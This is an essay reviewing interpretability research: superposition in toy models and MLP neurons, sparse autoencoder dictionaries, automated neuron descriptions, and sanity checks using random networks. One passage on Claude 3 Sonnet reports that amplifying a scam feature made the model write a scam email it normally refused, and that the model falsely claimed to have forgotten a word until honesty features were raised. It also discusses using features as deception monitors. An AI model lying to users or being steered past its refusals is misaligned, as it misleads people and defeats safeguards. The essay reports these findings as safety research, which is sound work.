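The experiments with correlated concepts matter more for reading neurons. When two concepts usually appeared together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had room, and merged them into one direction if it was very short of room. Concepts that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. So even in the toy model, which concepts share space isn't random. Cammarata's description of superposition as a theory on which a neuron's groupings tell you almost nothing is cruder than the 2022 results, though many researchers did understand it that way.

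All of this assumes that a concept is represented as a direction and its strength as a length, and that concepts combine by addition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found evidence against this in ordinary language models. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for their own task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one. These results show that a model's response to a vector can depend on much more than its direction. They don't show that models usually work this way, because vectors optimised to produce these effects may be unlike anything that arises on normal text.

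### Storing concepts and computing with them

After 2022, people often treated three claims as one: that networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, that trained language models do this, and that the neurons in their MLP layers compute with concepts stored this way. The toy model demonstrates only the first claim, which later researchers have continued to accept without serious challenge.

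Computation is harder because the noise from one step feeds into the next. Elhage and colleagues trained a second kind of network to output the absolute value of each input. The exact method uses two neurons per concept:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Forty neurons can therefore compute exact absolute values for at most 20 concepts. The researchers gave the network 100 concepts and 40 neurons. Each neuron served a single concept when the concepts were common, but when they were rare, many neurons served several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 concepts.

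In one pattern described in "Toy Models of Superposition", a neuron reads one concept with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, then writes to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first concept has value 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it writes a correct 1 to the first output and a large error of 4 to the second. If the second concept has value −1, the activation is 0.5, and the neuron writes a correct 1 to the second output and a small error of 0.25 to the first. An extra neuron is needed to correct the large error. It pushes the second output far below zero whenever the first concept would have corrupted it, and the final ReLU sets that output to zero.

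Many neurons in the same networks had a large weight for one main concept and small weights for others, so their strongest activations appeared to reflect a single concept, while their weaker ones appeared to reflect a mix. Researchers had already seen this pattern in real language models.

Braun and colleagues (2025) later reported a toy model that seemed to be a more dramatic example, appearing to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's better-than-expected performance to a small, unintended mixture of the other inputs in the target outputs, which the network learned to match. Removing the mixture eliminated the advantage. That refutes this example, but the absolute-value networks are still evidence that small networks can compute in superposition when trained on a task that rewards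 it.

### Overlap in the residual stream

In trained language models, some overlap is unavoidable when there are more tokens than residual stream dimensions. The model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its direct path from the current token to the prediction of the next has about 16.8 million connections, one for each pair of tokens. All of them pass through the same 256 dimensions, so the network cannot set them independently.

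The drawback of superposition is visible when the model spells out ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the right continuation is "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, which can only make the predictions worse. It presumably exists because other, useful connections share the same few dimensions.

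This is unusually good evidence because the concepts are tokens, so nobody needs to argue about whether they are the right ones. The rest of the analysis replaces the MLP layer with a dictionary of learned units, and its results depend on that choice. Deleting the least effective 70% of the connections between all units raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats. Even so, the helpful connections outnumbered the model's 2.9 million parameters, as you would expect if a small network were imitating a larger one. The researchers suspect that a better set of units would need fewer connections.

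The claim that models store overlapping directions has therefore carried over from toy models to language models, at least for the residual stream. It is less clear how much overlap large models have. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring it from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. This measure depends on the autoencoder having found the right concepts, so it can't independently confirm the theory that justified training the autoencoder.

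### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in MLP neurons. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but they limited theirs to at most k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1, to see how few were enough to detect a concept. They tested over 100 concepts in seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

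Early layers looked like the toy model. The researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. Many single neurons seemed to detect one of these almost perfectly, but tests on much more text showed that they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among others. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a list of top examples would have left out nearly everything else it responded to.

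The sum of three such neurons, however, separated "social security" from every other combination of tokens in the data almost perfectly. Each neuron also responded to other phrases, but the three shared few of them. This scheme suits word sequences well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given position, so these phrases don't interfere with each other there.

This is the best direct evidence in a language model for concepts spread over shared MLP neurons. But the researchers computed the sum of the three neurons, and good separation by that sum doesn't show that the model uses it. An MLP layer adds up what its neurons write to the residual stream, so one could check whether the three neurons write something in common and whether removing that shared part worsens predictions specifically after "social security".

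Gurnee and colleagues had also predicted that neurons in superposition would combine large input weights with large negative offsets, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This is weaker evidence for superposition, because a neuron that must respond to two words together but to neither alone needs a negative offset even if it detects nothing else.

In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or US patents. One was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Switching off a single French neuron in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. The researchers stressed how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron, for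 instance, also fired on French names in text written in other languages.

A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe for "living female footballer" will need all three, though each has a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition, and they often can't distinguish it from superposition using their probes.

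### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

In November 2026, Linsefors argued in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers use "something like superposition-type compression" in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

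Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, argues in part that sharing neurons among concepts would add too much interference. Reading one concept from overlapping directions in the residual stream already picks up a little of the others. A network could correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

The residual stream also needs much more compression. In the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, 524,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, or 128 neurons per number. Lastly, Linsefors cites a parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into separate parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

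The strength of the argument from noise depends on what the neurons compute. In the toy arithmetic, interference falls with the square of p. The phrases that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers are very rare and mutually exclusive, so interference there should be close to its minimum. The argument that error correction takes resources is stronger, because the absolute-value network uses a neuron to clean up interference. A method that misses rarely used parts will count too few active parts, so the count is only as reliable as the method.

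A more basic objection is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. But the number of facts a model can store depends on its parameters, and each neuron in that Pythia model has 8,192 weights. If each weight could hold just one bit, and picking the right answer from a million took 20 bits, one neuron's weights could store about 400 facts.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an MLP layer can reach this kind of efficiency. They set the layer's weights with a formula instead of training it, and it stored F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. It also worked inside a transformer block. In a Hebbian memory, every stored pair adds its own contribution to the same weights, so the result is strong evidence against the general claim that shared weights are too noisy for recall. It doesn't show whether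 training produces anything similar. A trained model might instead identify a fact through a combination of neurons that each have a clear meaning, as with the living female footballer. With 20 yes-or-no properties, it could tell a million things apart.

Some recent findings about neurons fit both views. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This is compatible with superposition, which predicts that concepts sharing a neuron should rarely coincide. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models in the same family need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. A neuron would be needed often if 50 rare concepts shared it or if it had one common meaning.

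Linsefors is probably right that the evidence for overlap in the residual stream doesn't apply to neurons, though many researchers had assumed that it did. This view is weakest for early layers. For the rest of the network, the claim that MLP neurons compute in superposition is largely untested. Researchers have inferred it from mixed neurons and toy models, and if Cammarata's re-analysis holds, the car-and-dog circuit is no longer evidence for it.

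### What researchers stopped doing

If neurons are arbitrary mixtures of concepts, studying them and following the weights between them is a waste of time until someone has separated those concepts. Cammarata argues that this is why the field stopped studying neurons and weights directly and began using a second model to extract lists of concepts.

Among other options, Elhage and colleagues had considered training networks without superposition, which was easy in the toy models but made them somewhat less accurate. They expected large models to perform much worse without superposition, but thought mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each token, should have less of it. In preliminary audits, Cammarata found neurons in such models about as readable as in ordinary ones. This counts slightly against that prediction, though readability and superposition aren't the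 same thing. Learning a dictionary after training had the practical advantage of not requiring changes to how models were trained.

Safety was also part of the motive. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every concept in a model, so that researchers could eventually say, for example, that nothing related to deception takes part in certain circuits. A layer of mostly readable neurons isn't enough for that, because the dangerous concept might be in the unreadable part, so researchers with this goal had reason to want complete dictionaries even if most neurons turned out to be readable.

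The evidence didn't require researchers to abandon neurons altogether. The toy networks often had neurons with a single meaning alongside neurons with several in the same layer, and Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks. By 2023, Gurnee and colleagues had found many neurons with mixed meanings in early layers and apparently dedicated neurons in middle layers, and recommended concentrating on the early ones. A reasonable response would have been to train dictionaries on the early layers, keep studying neurons elsewhere, and compare the two methods on the same model. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they could still present the result as a first.

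## Ratings of how interpretable neurons and dictionary features are

Researchers came to favor sparse autoencoders largely because of ratings. People and language models judged how well short descriptions fitted neurons and dictionary features from the same model. The dictionary features scored much higher in both 2023 and 2024. The conclusions we can draw about neurons depend on how the dictionary features were made and what the raters looked at.

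### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network whose training target is its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model under study, converts it into a long list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

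The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_e measures the evidence for one dictionary feature, b_e sets how much evidence is needed, and ReLU turns negative results into zeros. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the direction of one dictionary feature, and b_d is a fixed starting point. Training minimises

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many dictionary features at once. The penalty adds up the features' activations instead of counting the active features, because training works by small adjustments and a count doesn't change smoothly. Making f tiny and the decoder's columns very long would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each column at one.

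The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate activations, an error called shrinkage. If a single dictionary feature should have activation a and the autoencoder gives it activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, f is 0.9.

In the example of three concepts in two neurons, suppose the encoder's rows are the directions for car, dog and past tense, with no offsets. A car alone gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. A car and a dog together give 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after ReLU, so the rebuilt vector is only half as long as it should be. A search for the fewest entries that add up to the input would have found one car and one dog, but the encoder has just one step and can't search. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limitation because they worried that a stronger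 method might recover concepts that the model, whose layers also work in single steps, could not use.

The size of the dictionary affects which units it contains. In the same two-neuron layer, a dictionary with six entries, one for each concept and one for each pair, can rebuild each of these inputs exactly with one active entry. (Each encoder row is twice the entry's direction, with an offset of −1.) For an input with both a car and a dog, this removes the reconstruction error and leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged, so the overall loss falls even though half the entries now represent pairs of concepts.

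Researchers must also choose which activations to use, how much data to collect and how large to make λ. They can't make these choices from the loss alone, because nobody has a list of the correct dictionary features to compare with. Bricken and colleagues relied partly on inspecting the results and on how often each dictionary feature was active. Some features never became active, so during training the researchers repeatedly reset them to point at inputs the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

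The idea is older than language models. Olshausen and Field introduced sparse coding to explain how neurons in the brain might represent natural images with a few active elements at a time. Their learned elements modelled the neurons themselves, whereas in interpretability the learned elements are supposed to explain data consisting of the neurons' activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, also trace the method through work on word vectors and other embeddings, and through a 2021 study that applied dictionary learning to transformers, using no more dictionary entries than dimensions.

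### SoLU and the two-minute rating

Before turning to dictionaries, Anthropic tried to make the neurons themselves easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that an MLP layer applies to its neurons with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one and gives the largest numbers most of the total. A neuron's share therefore falls as the values of other neurons rise. When each value is multiplied by its share, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This shrinks a concept spread over four neurons much more than a concept with its own neuron.

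Some of the authors rated 660 neurons from models with 1 to 64 layers, without knowing which kind of model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were marked interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

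SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the layer's output removed this loss in performance, but the same step can restore a pattern that SoLU has shrunk. Concepts spread over several neurons could therefore survive at activations too small for a rater to notice. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron with one clear meaning at its strongest activations may have others at weaker ones. The result still supports the claim that SoLU makes strong activations easier to read in smaller models, but no longer the stronger claim that these neurons have only one meaning.

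Anthropic also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly in that context and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of

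¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it detects both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. A low rating can show that a neuron is mixed, but not that superposition is the reason. A dictionary wouldn't help either, because the neuron's activation is identical for A and B.

### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

People can't rate every neuron in a large model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues replaced the human rater with GPT-4, which described all 307,200 MLP neurons of a GPT-2 model as part of a three-step method.

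1. An explainer model sees passages with the neuron's activation marked on each token and writes a short description, such as "names of cities".
2. A simulator model sees only the description and some other passages, and predicts the activation on every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Most neurons scored badly. According to the trade-press article *Model Behavior*, about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, had highly accurate descriptions. In their notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that scores fell sharply as the model being explained got larger.

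A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that the explainer failed to identify its meaning, or that the simulator made poor predictions from a good description. A high score shows that the description predicts the neuron's activations on the chosen passages, but not how the neuron affects the model's output.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested each description first as a claim that the neuron is active on all text about a concept and on no other text, then as a claim that the neuron helps cause the model's behaviour with that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence under GPT-4's scoring had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect. These results show that many of the best descriptions are not complete accounts of their neurons. Anthropic still adopted the scoring method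 within months and used it on dictionary features.

### The median neuron scores zero

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused on one with 4,096. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU ratings, they sampled passages across the whole range of a unit's activations, from barely active to the maximum.

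One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, did the human rating without knowing whether a unit was a neuron or a dictionary feature. He wrote a description and scored it on this rubric:

| What he judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the description | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the unit strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the output tokens that the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, whether the ones that do stand clearly apart | 0–1 |
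| How specific the description is | 0–3 |

Jermyn rated 412 activation ranges from 162 neurons and dictionary features. The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its output tokens can't earn the extra point. The median score was 12 for dictionary features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't come up with any description.

This is far below the 35% of neurons that passed in 2022, but the two tests measured different things. A neuron that responds most strongly to dates and weakly to a dozen other things could pass the 2022 test and fail the 2023 one. The 2023 test is better evidence about whether a neuron has one meaning, but it relies on one person's judgement and a very small model.

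Claude's automated scores favoured dictionary features too. Claude also had to use a description of each unit to pick out which output tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time on average for dictionary features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%. This test is especially useful because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's output, so its features could not have been optimized for the test.

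One dictionary feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through single neurons would have missed the feature. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum, the model wrote Arabic text. They chose this example because Arabic characters are easy to identify by computer, and it is much more clear-cut than a typical feature.

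The size of the advantage depends partly on which text the raters used. Claude's main scores came from passages of which at least half activated the unit to some degree. When the researchers weighted the passages to reflect ordinary text, many dictionary features fell to scores near zero, while neurons changed less. The reason is simple arithmetic. If an entry is active on one token in 100,000 and its description wrongly predicts activity on one in 1,000, the description produces about 100 false alarms for every correct hit. (Automated scores have another problem, since entries learned from a network with shuffled weights also did well on them.)

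Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and again found many interpretable features, replicating that part of the result. He found that 92% of the features were spread over many neurons, which suggests that most didn't just duplicate single neurons. But more than half of his dictionary consisted of rarely active features with nearly identical encoder weights, and he couldn't interpret what they shared.

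### Millions of dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model learns little about the world, and many researchers doubted that the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On a typical token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and these together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were dead.

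The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable, a division by zero and bugs in three programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made Claude invent an error message for working code, and lowering it made Claude predict the output that broken code would have given without the bug.

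Claude 3 Opus wrote and scored descriptions of 100 random dictionary features and 100 random MLP neurons, and the features again scored significantly higher. For 82% of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. This is good evidence that the dictionary contained something new. The other 18% weren't necessarily copies of neurons, since even a correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

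Opus also graded how well about 1,000 activations of each showcased entry matched the entry's description. This measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the entry is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present. A safety monitor needs both, because an entry that is active only during deception is of little use if it misses most cases.

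The dictionaries included entries for security flaws, backdoors, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons and scam emails. Raising the scam entry could make Claude write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely said that it had. Raising an entry for internal conflict, or one for honesty, made it admit that it still had the word.

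Templeton and colleagues cautioned that finding a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies, since any model that can discuss lying must represent it somehow. They also wrote that their work had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety. Steering usually required setting features to values beyond any seen on normal text, so it is weak evidence about what they do in ordinary use.

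They compared the entries with directions computed by subtracting average activations, using the same few examples that had helped them find the entries. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. These failures may be due more to the shortage of data than to the method.

### Coffee, coffins and Llama

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders can't access its activations to test those particular entries. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) instead tried to reproduce the main results on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

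The basic results held up. An entry for coffee was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and more strongly when the text was more closely related to coffee. Increasing its activation changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Entries for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as labelled, but others did not.

| Label | Layer | What activated it |
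|---|---|---|
| references to coffee | 29 | The letters "coff", as in "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and its variations or related concepts | 18 | The letters "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" |
| references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | The word "exposure", even in photography |
| references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts | 15 | More than 96% of all tokens |

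The problem with the first of these is the label more than the unit. The explainer was given mostly passages about coffee and mislabelled the entry. Lowering the entry's activation made the model replace "coffin" with words such as "casket", so its effect matched its activations. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that neurons in the last layers often help spell out words token by token, for example by responding to "st" and making "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". An entry for "coff" near the end of a 32-layer model may do something similar.

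Five entries in layer 18 had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and checked which entry responded most. The entry with the matching label responded most for only two of the five lists, so the labels were a poor guide to choosing between the entries.

Steering was also unpredictable. A small increase in a tennis entry changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because each result was a single random sample, which a small disturbance can change. Ronge and colleagues picked their cases by hand and don't estimate how common the failures are.

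Their study therefore supports the 2024 claims that larger language models contain readable dictionary features and that researchers can use some of them to steer the models. It also shows that automatic labels are not reliable enough to use without checking. No one outside Anthropic has tested whether the safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet would pass similar checks.

Labels matter more for dictionaries than for neurons because dictionaries have so many entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the public dictionaries for two small Gemma models alone need tens of millions of descriptions. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, developed cheaper scoring tests, such as asking a model to pick out the passages that activate a unit. It put the cost of describing 1.5 million entries for GPT-2 at $1,300 with an open model,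 compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. With so many labels, few people will check any given one by hand.

### Were the neurons or the raters at fault?

The same raters judged neurons and dictionary features, so weak raters can't fully explain the gap in ratings, but they could have widened it. Anthropic asked Claude for succinct descriptions, which suit units that are rarely active. In random passages, on average 88% of dictionary feature activations were zero, compared with 54% for neurons. A neuron that is active in more situations may need a longer description even if it makes sense. Dictionary features had this advantage because the sparsity penalty pushed their activations toward zero during training.

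Better evidence comes from experiments that kept the neurons the same and changed the explainer. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions, and by using more capable explainers. Even GPT-4 did worse than people at the time. So some of the low scores from 2023 reflected poor descriptions.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, later improved the method. It fine-tuned one model to write descriptions and another, the simulator, to predict activations from them, then generated several descriptions of each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. This produced better descriptions of the same neurons at low cost, which is strong evidence that the first catalogue underestimated how well language can describe neurons. It doesn't show by how much, because a better simulator can raise the score of an unchanged description,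 and choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours descriptions that happen to suit the simulator.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own internals described them better than other models did, even more capable ones. Interpretability scores based on explanations from GPT-4 or Claude may therefore be too low because the explainer is a different model from the one it describes.

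But the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI also improved its scores by training models with different activation functions, which changes the neurons but not the explainer. The neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet also scored worse than its dictionary features, so the 2023 result wasn't limited to a model with 512 neurons.

The effect of model size is hard to judge. Neurons in a very small layer should be more mixed, because there are few of them to share among its tasks, but OpenAI's scores fell in larger models. When the benefit of SoLU shrank in their largest model, Elhage and colleagues suggested this might be because its neurons represented more sophisticated concepts that a rater couldn't recognise in two minutes.

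On balance, the ratings support the claim that neurons in these models were harder to describe briefly than dictionary features, but not the popular conclusion that a typical neuron has no describable meaning. Supporting that conclusion would require tests with a good explainer, longer descriptions and larger models. Researchers at Goodfire did not run new description tests on current models until 2026.

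### What dictionaries leave out

A list of all the neuron activations in an MLP layer is exact, because they fully determine what the layer contributes. With a dictionary, there is always something left over:

x = x̂ + error

In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with those rebuilt from 4,096 dictionary entries kept 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the baseline, a model with its MLP layer switched off, is very low. Bricken and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch with even a small MLP in place of the original could reach similarly high percentages.

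The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. When Templeton and colleagues steered the model, they added this error back unchanged so that the rest of the model would keep working normally. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the model was still using information that no dictionary feature described.

Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model might still represent a missing concept through a combination of other entries, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the concept is absent. These gaps are a serious problem for anyone hoping to show that no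 concept related to deception takes part in a decision, because such a concept could be rare or could be in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

The move to dictionaries also discarded much of the earlier work on neurons, though some findings survived in a new form. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron for base64, a way of writing data as seemingly random letters and digits. In the one-layer model of 2023, the closest neuron also responded to code and parts of web addresses, but the dictionary had an entry specific to base64. The 2022 study also described neurons that split as models grew, such as one for hexadecimal numbers that became several for individual characters. Dictionary entries showed the same pattern in 2024, called "feature splitting", when one entry for San Francisco became two in the medium dictionary and eleven in the largest.

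OpenAI's catalogue had no such successor. It describes the neurons of one GPT-2 model, so a dictionary for another model can't be used to check its descriptions. Researchers tested the most confident descriptions in 2023 but left most of the 307,200 untested.

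## Null models, repeat runs and task benchmarks for dictionary features

A good rating shows that a description fits a unit's activations, but the unit might still reflect the input text more than anything the model learned. It might also appear in one dictionary and not in another, or be less useful than a direction computed from a few labelled examples. In 2025, researchers began to test dictionary features for all three problems.

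### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, some brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. The salmon served as a null model, a system that can't contain the thing under study. If an analysis detects that thing anyway, the same result in a real system is much weaker evidence.

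In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on versions of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries from each dictionary, and each description was scored by how well a model could use it to tell which highlighted tokens had really activated the entry. In many settings, entries from random networks scored about as well as entries from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

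Random networks can produce readable entries because their inputs already have structure. Each token enters a transformer as a fixed vector. Suppose an activation x is the sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same few things along new directions. An autoencoder can find those directions although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the trained weights but giving every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred. Scores then fell to near chance.

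Some entries from random networks look convincing until you read the examples. One, from the 6.9-billion-parameter model before any training, had a label that mentioned people who train others, but it was active on the word "trainers" even in an advertisement for running shoes. Another was active on "Christian" both in a sentence about Christian leaders and in the name Hans Christian Andersen.

To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely an entry's activation spreads over different tokens. If π(v) is the share that falls on token v, the entropy is

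H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v)

An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 50 tokens has an entropy of about 3.9. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. The average readability score did not show this difference. The entropy results suggest that dictionaries do capture something from training, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude otherwise.

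### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder at random values in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

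In the main result, the soft-frozen version scored close to ordinary autoencoders on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). This is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-freezing rule left each entry plenty of room to move towards a real concept. If r is the random starting direction and t is any direction perpendicular to it, both of unit length, the vector 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with t. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

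The stricter versions are better controls, and there the ordinary autoencoders usually won. They explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 60% when either the encoder or the decoder was random. On the fact-editing test they scored 0.72–0.74, against 0.57–0.63. But on sparse probing, which picks the single entry that best predicts a label such as the topic of a news story, a dictionary with random decoder directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the ordinary one. With 73,728 entries to choose from, one of them will often predict the label by luck. (The random-decoder version still had a trained encoder, so it had learned when each entry should be active.)

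Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found three). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common directions. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions. How often this happens in language models is harder to say, because the directions in this experiment were random and occurred independently.

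### Testing against a stated alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the argument to every unit of analysis. It treats an interpretability result as a statistical estimate that researchers should test against a specific alternative explanation. They can use a random network, shuffled labels, a rotated activation space, a single randomised layer or a half-trained copy of the model as the comparison. Each rules out a different explanation. Random layers on top of trained word vectors, for example, show how much of a finding was already present in the words.

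The test itself is simple. Apply the method to the real network and to B null networks, then calculate

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Even 20 null networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or just under 0.05.

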